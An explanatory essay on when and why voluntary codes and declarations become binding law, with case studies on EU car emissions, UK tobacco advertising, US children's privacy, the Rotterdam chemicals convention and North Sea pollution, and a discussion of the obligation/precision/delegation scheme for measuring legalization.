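# When and why soft law becomes hard law

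## Soft law, hard law and the ways one becomes the other

Soft law consists of norms that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding, or bind only weakly. Examples include codes of practice, pledges, guidelines and international declarations. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, usually precise, that a court or agency can interpret and enforce. Governments and industries often begin with soft law. Some of it later becomes binding through a statute, regulation, treaty or court ruling, a change called hardening. The rest stays voluntary, sometimes for decades. European carmakers, British tobacco companies and American websites all worked under voluntary rules before legislators intervened. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have signed similar voluntary commitments on safety.

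A weekly alcohol limit in a doctor's advice leaflet is an everyday example of soft law, because nobody is fined for exceeding it. A speed limit is hard law. The number is posted on a sign, police enforce it, and drivers can dispute their tickets in court.

Two arrangements lie between advice, such as a leaflet, and binding law, such as a speed limit. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that firms adopt without being legally required to, whether alone, together or by agreement with a government. Age ratings for American films are an example, since no federal statute requires studios to submit films for rating. Under co-regulation, a statute sets the duty and industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting it. For example, an American children's website can meet its privacy duties by following guidelines written by an industry group and approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),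 the US consumer protection agency.

Soft and hard law differ by degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, reserve "hard" for precise, binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret and apply, and treat the many weaker combinations of those features as softer forms.

### Binding, strict and obeyed are three different things

People who call a rule "tough" may mean that it is binding, that it demands a lot, or that firms follow it, and any of these can be true without the others. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) gave political scientists their standard measure of how law-like a rule is. They deliberately left out how much a rule demands and whether it is followed. They point out that a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a domestic statute. And if compliance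 were part of the definition of law, nobody could ask whether turning a rule into law improves compliance.

Cars and cigarettes illustrate most of the combinations. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average CO2 emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the Japanese and Korean associations followed with the same target for 2009. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results. British tobacco law is the opposite case, a binding rule that shopkeepers ignored. In *The UK*, a chapter of their book on global tobacco control, Cairney, Studlar and Mamudu (2012) describe how the ban on selling tobacco to children has been weakly implemented since 1908. *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, a chronology by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), includes a survey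 figure for 1975.

| Rule | Binding? | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers' commitment (1998) | No | 140 g/km on average by 2008 | Missed, at 152.3 g/km |
| Korean carmakers' commitment (1999) | No | 140 g/km on average by 2009 | Nearly met, at 141.8 g/km |
| EU car emissions regulation (2009) | Yes | 130 g/km on average, phased in from 2012 to 2015 | European fleet as a whole passed the 2012 step in 2009 |
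| UK ban on tobacco sales to under-16s (1908) | Yes | No sales at all | 86% of tobacconists sold cigarettes to children in 1975 |

The EU regulation is the exception here. In 2012 only 65% of new cars had to comply, and the European Commission found that the European fleet as a whole had met that requirement three years early. However, the Commission had no data to check each manufacturer separately, and the recession had pushed buyers towards smaller cars. The binding rule therefore started at a level the fleet had already reached on average, whereas the earlier voluntary target had been hard enough that European manufacturers missed it.

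Hardening therefore changes only the first property. A legislature can raise or lower a code's demands in the same act that hardens it. The text of the statute cannot show whether firms obey it afterwards.

### The routes from soft to hard

The most familiar route is through a legislature, which writes a voluntary norm into statute. Sometimes the link is clear from the text. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) opens with recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, and these list the carmakers' commitments by date and target. The lawmakers also kept the basic design of the commitments, an average across new cars, and limited the rule to new passenger cars expressly for consistency with those commitments. They changed the number from 140 to 130 grams and added a charge for each year from 2012 in which a manufacturer exceeds its target. Researchers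 can identify this route in other fields by looking for a preamble or explanatory memorandum that cites the voluntary code, and for definitions, metrics or thresholds that match it.

Legislatures also replace codes without copying them. The UK government and the tobacco industry made their first agreement on advertising in 1971 and amended it repeatedly up to 1994. In 2002 Parliament replaced this approach with an advertising ban. According to ASH, the 1971 terms called for a warning on each pack and a line in press and poster adverts referring to that warning. The ban took little from these terms, so a search for matching language would miss the connection. In such cases, the evidence is the sequence of events and the reasons ministers and legislators gave.

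A regulator can turn soft law into hard law without a new statute if it already has the power to make rules. The evidence is a regulation that cites an outside standard by title and edition, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration built much of its first rulebook this way in 1971, from safety standards that private bodies had published for voluntary use. A regulator may also make compliance with a code a condition of a licence, in which case the evidence is in the licence rather than the rulebook.

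Between states, a treaty is the equivalent of a statute. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as Abbott and colleagues note, imposes binding obligations, spells out concepts that the declaration only sketched, and creates modest institutions to oversee them. This kind of change is easy to identify because a treaty has a text, a list of ratifications and a date of entry into force. The Peace Palace Library's *Soft law*, a research guide from the international law library in The Hague, describes a slower route, in which a soft norm hardens into customary international law. This is far harder to date, because custom forms through what states do and what they believe the law requires of them, and there may be no single document that marks the change.

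In the fourth route, private bodies still write the code, but a statute gives it legal effect. The statute imposes a duty and provides that a firm which follows an approved code has met it. Lawyers call such a clause a safe harbor, and the US children's privacy bill of 1998 had one. According to the FTC's *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, the clause would let industry groups write guidelines for their own sectors, subject to government approval, and would give them a strong reason to do it well. The signs of this route are a clause that treats compliance with a code as compliance with the law and an official decision approving particular codes. The code stays optional, but a firm that doesn't follow it must still comply with the statute.

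The last route is through the courts. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an industry code is useful evidence of what careful firms do. If courts come to treat departure from the code as a sign of carelessness, firms that never signed it have a reason to follow it. This change appears in judgments that cite the code, in jury instructions, and often first in advice from insurers and company lawyers, but not in statutes.

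Existing law against deception can also make a firm answer for its own published promises. This resembles the court route, but it does not harden the whole code. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the FTC charged that the website GeoCities had given members' details to third parties beyond what the members had agreed to, and GeoCities settled. But such a case depended on a promise, and the FTC's survey that year found that only 14% of US commercial websites gave visitors any notice of what they did with personal data. The FTC told Congress that it was not clear its existing powers reached every case involving children, and gave this as its main reason for wanting a statute.

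Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, four months after the FTC reported that self-regulation by websites was not working.

Soft law can work against hard law as well as lead to it. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that the two are often antagonists in international affairs. A soft instrument may exist because someone wanted to counter or prevent a hard one. Historians of British tobacco policy are unsure which role the advertising agreements played. Cairney and colleagues set out two readings. In the first, the agreements were ineffective, and served to keep industry and government on close terms while giving the appearance of control. In the second, they were statements of intent, a normal tool of British government, with stronger measures to follow if they disappointed. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a later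 article on the lessons of tobacco control, supports the first reading and describes the agreements as ineffective. The thirty-one years between the first agreement and the statute fit either reading, since they could reflect a long trial of the agreements or a successful effort to delay legislation.

### Why a list of hardened codes cannot show the cause

The carmakers' commitment, the tobacco agreements and children's privacy guidelines all ended in legislation, and in each case critics or officials had concluded that the voluntary approach was falling short. *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022), from the European environmental policy institute IEEP, attributes the 2009 regulation to the failure of voluntary agreements. These cases might suggest that codes become law when firms break them.

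The list can mislead because it contains only codes that became law. Suppose that 20 of 100 voluntary codes harden, and that investigators had documented serious breaches in 16 of those 20 and in 64 of the 80 that stayed voluntary. Codes with documented breaches then harden at the same rate as codes without them, one in five (16 of 80 and 4 of 20). Breaches make no difference in this invented example, but someone who studied only the 20 hardened codes could not discover that. They might take breaches for a cause because 80% of those codes had them. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

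Some codes have stayed voluntary. American tobacco companies had an advertising code that, like the British one, was based on the premise that smoking is an adult choice. According to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*, the industry systematically violated both codes, yet as of 2021 the American companies had still evaded most legal restrictions on advertising and promotion. Britain, by contrast, later adopted a comprehensive advertising ban.

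Online privacy offers a closer comparison because the country, legislature, agency and year are the same. In June 1998 the FTC published results for 212 children's websites and 674 general commercial sites. About nine in ten sites in each group collected personal data. Some 54% of the children's sites disclosed something about their practices, compared with 14% of the general sites, though fewer than 10% of the children's sites gave parents any control. Although the children's sites did much better on disclosure, they were the ones Congress regulated within months.

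For adults, the agency held back, pointing to promising industry efforts and asking for more time. Two years later, in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), a majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a general privacy law after finding that self-regulation alone was not enough. In a random sample of sites that collected personal data, only 20% had even partly implemented all four accepted principles: notice to users, choice over how data is used, access to one's own data, and security. Congress has still not passed such a law, and *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that experts saw almost no chance of one that year.

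These two cases show that neither bad survey results nor a recommendation from the responsible agency is sufficient to produce a statute. They do not show what was sufficient. Children attract more sympathy than adults, a law protecting them affects fewer businesses, and the agency asked for it two years before it asked for the other law. Any or all of these differences could have mattered.

Comparing codes that hardened with codes that stayed voluntary is also difficult because a code's classification can change over time. An observer in 2000 would have classed the British tobacco agreements as voluntary, after 29 years. Classification also depends on the level of government, so the same code can count as both hardened and voluntary. Congress has not turned soft law on adult privacy into hard law, but Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, counts 23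 American states with comprehensive privacy laws.

The comparison has to test a set of proposed triggers, events or conditions that raise the chance that binding law will replace or back a voluntary code. One is a legislative threat, such as the UK health minister's 1967 announcement that the government would legislate on cigarette promotion, a threat that ASH records as never carried out. Another is a crisis or scandal that brings a harm into public view. Official monitoring can document noncompliance, as the FTC's surveys did. Trade rules and the appeal of a single market can lead firms to advocate for law. CCIA, the technology trade association whose report Jones describes, wants one national privacy framework to replace the differing state laws. Lawsuits can make it expensive to ignore a code. Some institutional conditions work against all of these triggers and keep codes voluntary. In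 the privacy case, one of them was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A privacy lawyer told Quinlan that some of the federal bills had failed because lawmakers from California and other states would not give up their existing laws.

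## Measuring how hard a rule is: obligation, precision and delegation

To test whether scandals or lawsuits turn codes into law, a researcher must first record how law-like each code was before and after the event. Abbott and colleagues published a scheme for this in 2000, which scores a rule on the three dimensions of what political scientists call legalization. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret, apply and extend it. The scheme's model of hard law is a US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. It binds American residents, its requirements are unambiguous, and courts and an agency interpret and enforce it.

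### Indicators of high and low values

Obligation is highest when the parties accept an unconditional duty and make clear that they intend it to bind them. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, makes an embassy's archives inviolable at any time and wherever they are. Duties with conditions or escape clauses rank lower. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Hortatory duties, which only urge, rank lower still. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for instance, must "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Recommendations and guidelines come near the bottom, and texts whose drafters expressly deny any legal intent rank lowest. The best known of these texts is the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on security and cooperation in Europe. The governments specified that it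 could not be registered with the United Nations (UN) as a treaty.

A highly precise rule, such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", leaves only narrow questions of interpretation. Lawyers call a less precise rule, such as "Do not drive recklessly", a standard, because a court has to work out what it means in each situation. With the least precise rules, nobody can tell whether conduct complies. The labor agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement came close to this when it required governments to "provide for high labor standards". Precise rules are not always stricter. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally go 50 might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

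Delegation has two scales. For settling disputes, the highest level is a court that makes binding decisions and hears cases directly from private parties. The next levels down are binding arbitration, non-binding arbitration and mediation, and the lowest is plain bargaining between the parties. For making and carrying out rules, the highest level is a body that issues binding regulations and enforces them centrally. Monitoring and publicity rank well below that, and a forum for negotiation is at the bottom.

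### The eight combinations

Simplifying each dimension to high or low gives eight combinations. Abbott and colleagues list them roughly from the most law-like to the least.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
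| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) |
| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) |
| Low | Low | Moderate | High Commissioner on National Minorities, a European office for preventing conflict |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975) |
| Low | Low | Low | Balance of power between states |

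Obligation matters most in this ordering. Abbott and colleagues call it peculiarly important, apparently because it changes how states can respond to a breach. In their account, if a government breaks a binding treaty, the injured state can make a legal claim and seek reparation, and both sides have to argue about the text and its exceptions instead of simply asserting their interests. States have no legal remedy when a government ignores a non-binding declaration, though they can complain and apply political pressure.

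Delegation comes second because interpretation by third parties is central to how legal institutions work. Precision comes last because delegation can make up for imprecision. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade in very general terms, and courts have spent more than a century working out what that covers. European competition law developed in much the same way. Abbott and colleagues therefore treat many vague rules backed by a strong court as almost equal to full hard law. The Montreal Protocol is precise but ranks lower because it gave no outside body significant authority to apply it.

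Abbott and colleagues warn against reading the ordering strictly. Agenda 21 is above the Vienna ozone convention in their table, yet they accept that a strong but vague legal obligation might be more law-like than a detailed plan that binds nobody. Using only two values also forces some rough choices, such as rating the Helsinki Final Act high on precision in the table when they describe it as moderately precise in the text.

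Drafters can in principle combine any level of the three dimensions, but courts almost never receive authority over rules that are not binding. That is why the table lists the administrative delegation that goes with non-binding rules as "moderate". The law professor Andrew Guzman similarly observed in *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, that soft law agreements almost never use dispute resolution procedures. Many binding agreements also lack such procedures. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos found provisions for resolving disputes in about half of a random sample of treaties registered with the UN. The share was less than a third for environmental treaties and about twice that for human rights treaties.

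Precision can also reduce delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, note that a precise text counts as more legalized but may give less authority to the body that applies it. When governments were drafting the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, American negotiators pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime to avoid giving the court broad power.

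### Following a rule through time

International rules on the ozone layer became more law-like in stages. In 1985 governments adopted the binding Vienna Convention, but they wrote most of its commitments in general terms, or even as mere encouragement, and gave no independent institution authority over them. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, a detailed set of binding rules. Precision went from low to high, while obligation stayed high and delegation stayed low.

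Delegation rose afterwards as governments, through practice and later revisions, built a system for reviewing how countries carried out the protocol, including a noncompliance procedure. Abbott and colleagues judge that this procedure still falls short of third-party dispute resolution but appears to have had some effect on behavior. The rise, from low to somewhere in the middle, is too small to show up on a scale with only high and low scores.

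The 1985 convention was binding from the start, so this was not strictly a case of hardening. The move from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights was, and it increased obligation, precision and delegation together. The declaration also hardened as it contributed to customary international law, which national courts can apply, and as a number of countries incorporated it into their constitutions.

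In *Introduction*, the opening article of the journal issue in which the scheme appeared, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues describe a change that was mainly in obligation. Two UN bodies had issued voluntary guidelines on hazardous pesticides and chemicals, and governments later turned them into binding treaties. Goldstein and colleagues also stress that legalization is neither natural nor inevitable. International whaling rules stayed at about the same level of legalization for decades, even as their substance changed, and legalization seems to have fallen when governments moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

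### Scoring codes for firms

The scheme was built for relations between states but needs little change to apply to companies. Its definitions cover "other actors" as well as states, and its model of hard law is a domestic statute. One of its examples of low obligation, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, is already addressed to firms. Kalimo and Staal's *"Softness" in International Instruments* also examines instruments for transnational corporations.

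Codes for firms differ from agreements between states in two ways. First, significant agreements between states count as binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. A company's public pledge normally has no legal force of its own, although a contract, a licence or the law against deception may give it some. Second, a national legislature seldom has to create a court, because existing courts and often an existing agency can apply a rule once it is in a statute. Obligation and delegation are therefore likely to rise together when a code for firms becomes law, whereas the ozone treaties were binding for years with very little delegation.

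Delegation matters even while a code is voluntary. Where international institutions are weak, states usually interpret vague norms for themselves, including those that govern their own conduct. A firm that signs a vague code likewise interprets it for itself unless someone outside the firm checks its work.

The table below adapts the scheme into a simple coding rule for firms.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
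|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation: does the law require firms to comply? | No. Firms may drop the pledge or guideline | The code is optional but has legal effect through something else, such as a licence, contract or safe harbor | Yes, by statute or regulation, whether or not a firm agreed |
| Precision: would two outsiders with the same facts agree on whether a firm complied? | Rarely | In clear cases | Almost always |
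| Delegation: who decides whether a firm complied? | The firm | An outside body that can monitor and publish but not give orders | A court or agency whose decisions bind the firm |

It is better to apply this rule to one provision at a time, as it stood on a given date, because a single document can contain both firm duties and vague hopes. The three scores are more useful reported separately, because a total would treat a code that became more precise the same as one that became binding, and only a rise in obligation counts as hardening. Finer scales would probably add little, since Abbott and colleagues admit that precision is hard to measure except roughly.

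The European carmakers' 1998 commitment scores low on obligation and high on precision, since it set a numerical target and a deadline. It scores medium on delegation, because the European Commission tracked the results but could not fine anyone for missing the target. The 2009 regulation scores high on all three, because legislators added a legal duty and a means of enforcing it to a rule that was already precise. The American industry guidelines on children's privacy score medium on obligation, because the statute's safe harbor gives them legal effect.

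### Does the scheme miss what makes people obey?

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, argue that these three dimensions capture only the formal side of law, and suggest "legal bureaucratization" as a more accurate name. In their view, law influences people when they feel bound by it, and they feel bound when they think it legitimate. Legitimacy depends partly on the rules, which should be general, public, clear, fairly stable and possible to follow. It also depends on whether officials act in line with the rules and whether the people subject to them helped make them. Finnemore and Toope find the scheme's account of obligation circular, because it describes legal obligation by the procedures and arguments that follow from it without explaining where a sense of obligation comes from.

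Finnemore and Toope also doubt that law needs much precision or delegation to work. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that states should divide the continental shelf, the seabed off their coasts, on the basis of equity and in light of all the circumstances. This rule is very vague, yet they say it has shaped every later negotiation over the shelf. Human rights law outside Europe had no compulsory courts when they wrote, but they argue that it still affected world politics.

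The evidence that fits the scheme least well comes from Lutz and Sikkink, in the same journal issue as the scheme. They compared compliance with human rights law on torture, disappearances and democratic governance in Latin America. Compliance was worst on torture, the most legalized of the three areas, and best on democratic governance, the least legalized. They attributed the improvement to a broad change in social norms that spread across the region in the 1970s and 1980s.

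Three areas in one region is a small sample, and they differ in more than their legal form. For example, a government can hide torture more easily than the cancellation of an election. The finding also cannot refute the scheme as a measure, since the definition of legalization deliberately excludes compliance. Finnemore and Toope anticipated that defence but thought such a result should have prompted a rethink anyway. *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), by the editors of the journal issue, replied that the critics had not produced an equally coherent broader definition and invited them to design research to test their claims.

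Finnemore and Toope suspect that legitimacy comes first and helps determine where formal legal institutions spread, which is the more useful part of their critique for studying how codes harden. If they are right, a voluntary code that firms and the public regard as fair might be easier to turn into law than one that they resent, even if both have the same scores for obligation, precision and delegation. The article is now a standard text in the field, and Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007) reprints it alongside the article it criticizes.

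### Can law be more or less binding?

The international lawyer Jan Klabbers objects to the idea of a scale. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarize it in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, his article *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996) argues that law cannot be "more or less binding", so the concept of soft law is logically flawed. He borrows David Hume's remark that half rights and half obligations seem natural in everyday life but are absurd in law. Klabbers also examined cases in which courts had supposedly applied soft law, but according to Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, the cases do not show that they did. Guzman and Meyer, in *International Soft Law*, report that scholars do not agree on whether soft law is a coherent category.

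Klabbers rightly points out that an arms control treaty with a withdrawal clause is fully binding until a country withdraws. A treaty duty to "endeavor" is also binding, although it is hard to break. Raustiala adds that courts are unlikely to enforce many rules of constitutional law, yet nobody calls those rules soft law.

A yes-or-no test is also convenient for studying hardening, because it gives a date on which a rule became law. It would eliminate the "medium" score for obligation. If a regulator wrote an industry code into a licence, the code itself would remain non-binding and the licence condition would be the law. The medium score is still worth keeping, because a code with such legal backing gives firms a much stronger reason to comply than a bare pledge does. But the score describes the law around a code, so a researcher who uses it should name the licence, contract or statute that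 provides the backing.

The objection does not affect precision and delegation, which can vary by degree even if bindingness cannot. Shaffer and Pollack keep all three dimensions because governments use agreements with different characteristics to pursue particular aims, and the dimensions help to explain what governments were choosing between.

### Legal form and real demands

Raustiala agrees with Klabbers on bindingness but also wants to measure two things he separates from an agreement's legal form: its substance, meaning how much change it requires, and its structure, meaning the arrangements for monitoring and punishing noncompliance. He leaves out precision, arguing that precise rules are not better in themselves and that how much precision matters depends on the system of review, especially where an institution can fill in a vague standard later. Abbott and colleagues ranked precision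 last for a similar reason.

Substance is the important addition to these three measures, because some agreements require demanding changes of policy and others simply ratify what governments already do. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The White House fact sheet, which Raustiala quotes, described it as codifying reductions that the two presidents had already announced. The treaty hardened two political statements into law, but it required little of the two governments that they had not already promised.

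This also affects how to interpret compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately set substance aside, so their three scores are not enough to judge what a new law has achieved. A statute that copies current industry practice and one that forces expensive changes could both score high on obligation, precision and delegation. A fourth column recording what firms must do beyond their existing practice would distinguish them.

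### Why the scheme does not explain change

The scheme describes how hard a rule is but does not explain why a rule becomes harder or softer. Abbott and colleagues use comparative statics, a method borrowed from economics that compares outcomes under different conditions without tracing the path from one to the other. They state that this approach is not suitable for analyzing change over time, take no position on whether international law is becoming more legalized, and call the study of legal dynamics the logical next step.

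Finnemore and Toope raise a more basic objection. They argue that the scheme treats law as a finished object, when soft law is by nature still developing and how states treat it meanwhile helps shape what it becomes. On either view, the scores can show that governments made the ozone rules far more precise between 1985 and 1987. Explaining why they acted then, and why governments left the whaling rules at the same level for decades, requires a theory of what prompts lawmakers to act.

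## Why governments and firms start with soft law, and when they move on

In one such theory, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that governments choose between hard and soft law by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each for the issue at hand. They think a voluntary text is not simply a failed treaty, because governments often prefer soft law on its own merits, though they sometimes intend it as a step toward something binding.

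### What a binding rule buys and what it costs

The main attraction of hard law is credibility. A government that breaks a treaty may face legal sanctions and will find it harder to get others to trust its next promise. In the nineteenth century the United States frequently broke its treaties with Native American nations, and tried to limit the damage to its reputation by presenting them as different in kind from its agreements with European countries. Abbott and Snidal take this effort as a sign that the country's reputation would otherwise have suffered more widely. Writing a treaty into national law also adds credibility, because it gives citizens and companies a means of holding their own government to it.

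Hard law also helps with problems that nobody foresaw, because a court or committee can interpret the text as disputes arise. Shaffer and Pollack, who review this account before criticizing it, cite the World Trade Organization's committees and dispute panels as an example.

Many of the drawbacks of a binding agreement come at the start. Governments bargain longer and harder over a text that will bind them, and they give up some freedom of action, perhaps in a sensitive area. They also commit to a rule that may be hard to amend, when they may not yet know whether it is the right one. These drawbacks grow with the number of parties and the difficulty of ratification at home, and when a deal would benefit some countries much more than others. A non-binding declaration avoids most of them, and it can be more ambitious because nobody has to worry about enforcement.

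Guzman and Meyer add that sanctions between states usually hurt the state that imposes them as well as its target. Tougher sanctions deter some violations, but they do more damage when a violation happens anyway. If governments expect a fair number of breaches even under a treaty, a soft agreement may leave them all better off.

### What tips the balance

Suppose a treaty would prevent cheating that does 10 units of harm to a group of governments. Negotiating it would take effort they value at 4 units, and they would lose autonomy worth another 3. They also see a 50% chance that the rule will prove wrong, which would mean a loss of 10, so they count that risk as 5. The drawbacks total 12, more than the benefit, so the governments sign a declaration instead.

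After trying out the declaration for some years, the governments put the chance of a wrong rule at 20%. That risk now counts as 2, so the total for a treaty falls to 9, below the 10 for cheating, and a treaty becomes worthwhile. The governments could also switch without learning anything. If the harm from cheating rose from 10 to 13, they would want the original treaty despite their doubts about it.

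The effect of growing trust is less clear. Abbott and Snidal expect hard law where cheating is tempting and damaging, so governments that trust each other should need it less. The legal scholar David Trubek and his co-authors, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, expect soft law to build trust and shared ideas until the parties agree enough to make their standards binding. Both could be right, because trust may make a treaty easier to negotiate but also reduce the harm that the treaty would prevent. Which effect is larger is unclear from the theory.

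Firms like soft law for similar reasons, since they can write a code quickly and revise it themselves. Legislators may accept a code because they know less than the industry does and don't want to settle on a rule too early. But while a treaty binds only the states that accept it, a legislature can bind a company that objects. A domestic code can therefore become hard law when legislators change their minds, even if firms still prefer the code, which is why firms have reason to take a threat of legislation seriously.

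### Soft law as a planned first step

The 2000 article compared legal forms at a single moment. *Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) examines how states move from one form to another. States occasionally jump from little cooperation to a great deal, but more often they pass through weaker agreements first. Abbott and Snidal's explanation starts with uncertainty. Governments may not understand the problem well, know what their partners are capable of, or be able to predict the political reaction at home and abroad. A limited agreement lets them promise only what they are ready for and gives them time to learn more before they promise anything else.

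States can begin with a general framework treaty and add detail, as they did on the ozone layer. They can also begin with a few members and admit more, or begin with a non-binding text and later make it binding. States can combine these routes, and Abbott and Snidal expect the choice to depend on what governments are unsure about.

### How a voluntary chemicals procedure became the Rotterdam Convention

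International rules on trade in hazardous chemicals went from non-binding to binding over about twenty years. During the 1960s and 1970s, governments and the public grew concerned that companies were exporting pesticides banned at home to countries that could not assess the risks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, a step Hough links to the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued guidelines on chemicals in international trade in 1987. In 1989 the two organizations added a procedure called prior informed consent, under which exporters should not ship a listed chemical to a country that has refused it.

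UNEP/FAO's *Overview of the Prior Informed Consent and Information Exchange Procedures* (1995) describes how the voluntary version worked. For each listed chemical, the secretariat sent governments a document on its uses, its dangers and the controls other countries had imposed. An importing country had 90 days to accept the chemical, refuse it, set conditions or give an interim answer. To keep it from using the procedure to protect domestic industry, it had to apply the same decision to every exporting country and to its own manufacturers. The secretariat circulated the answers every six months, and exporting governments were responsible for passing them on to their companies and taking appropriate steps to prevent unwanted shipments.

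At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments planned to run the procedure as soon as possible and, "in the light of experience gained", to invite international organizations to work towards a binding instrument. An FAO meeting paper quotes the passage, and the history published by the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat gives the deadline as 2000. The plan is close to the staged learning that Abbott and Snidal describe, although governments set the goal before they had much experience. The secretariat sent out its first compilation of import decisions in August 1992, two months after the summit.

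Governments had more evidence when they decided to negotiate. The governing bodies of the FAO and UNEP authorized talks in November 1994 and May 1995, and by December 1995 the voluntary procedure had 144 participating countries and the support of leading chemical industry associations. Negotiators met from March 1996 to March 1998 and finished two years early. Governments adopted the convention in Rotterdam in September 1998 and, according to an FAO guide, transferred all 27 chemicals on the voluntary list to the binding one.

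The convention could enter into force only 90 days after its 50th ratification, which did not come until November 2003. In the meantime, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 July 1999* (1999) explains, governments kept the voluntary procedure but changed it to match the new treaty. They were now using soft law to practise applying rules they had already agreed. The convention entered into force on 24 February 2004, and the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat records that the voluntary procedure ended exactly two years later.

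Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, compared the 1989 procedure with the 1998 convention and found that the convention had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent. But the convention was not yet binding in 2000 and governments were following its rules voluntarily, so the improvement probably came from better rules rather than legal force.

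Hardening also changed how chemicals were listed. Under the voluntary procedure, a chemical became eligible once a single country had banned or severely restricted it after the start of 1992, and experts who did not represent their governments selected the candidates. The convention normally requires bans or severe restrictions in two countries from different regions, and then all the parties must agree by consensus. Chasek (2023), in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, reports that parties had failed to agree on listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, at every conference since 2006. Listing does not ban a chemical, but some producer countries and companies treat it as a step towards a ban and lobby against it.

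Governments identified 15 more chemicals for the procedure between 1998 and 2004, while it was still voluntary. The binding list had 54 entries in 2023, only about a dozen more than the original 27 plus those 15. The easier cases may have come first, so the consensus rule may not explain all of the slowdown. Still, the fight over chrysotile is the kind of hard bargaining that Abbott and Snidal count among the drawbacks of hard law.

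### Declarations and treaties around the North Sea

Around the North Sea, by contrast, soft law and hard law operated together. Ministers from the surrounding countries issued political declarations at a series of North Sea conferences. In 1987, for example, they agreed to roughly halve the nutrients flowing into vulnerable areas by 1995. Binding rules came from the OSPAR Convention, a treaty on the North-East Atlantic, and from the European Union.

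In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) compared this case with efforts to reduce air pollution across borders and to limit fisheries subsidies. They confirmed that governments accept ambitious goals more easily in soft law. Flexibility over who took part and which sectors a declaration emphasized mattered more than the usual explanations, avoiding ratification at home and overlooking the cost of complying. A conference of countries around one sea, for instance, can go ahead without the reluctant members of a larger organization.

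Ambitious declarations then put pressure on reluctant governments when negotiations turned to binding rules. Skjærseth and colleagues found that this pressure depended on how much political attention the issue attracted and whether governments broadly agreed about the risks and the options. The binding agreements were prepared more thoroughly, which made real changes in behavior more likely unless negotiators had weakened the targets. Part of hard law's advantage came from intrusive checks on what each country had done, but Skjærseth and colleagues point out that governments can build such checks into soft law too.

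A later chapter, *North Sea Pollution Control* (2012), concludes that the conferences, the OSPAR Convention and the EU each served a different function and that effective cooperation needed all of them. If so, a declaration can be effective by making other agreements stricter, without becoming law itself.

### When soft law competes with hard law

Shaffer and Pollack think that theories of this kind leave out conflict over who gains. Scholars often model international cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone prefers cooperation to its breakdown but each side is tempted to cheat. Monitoring and penalties solve that problem. Many negotiations are closer to a game called battle of the sexes. Suppose two countries are negotiating a common product standard. Under standard A, the first country gains 3 units and the second gains 1. Under standard B, the gains are reversed, and without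 a common standard neither country gains anything. Once they have settled on A, neither gains by departing from it alone, so the dispute is about which standard to choose and enforcement hardly matters.

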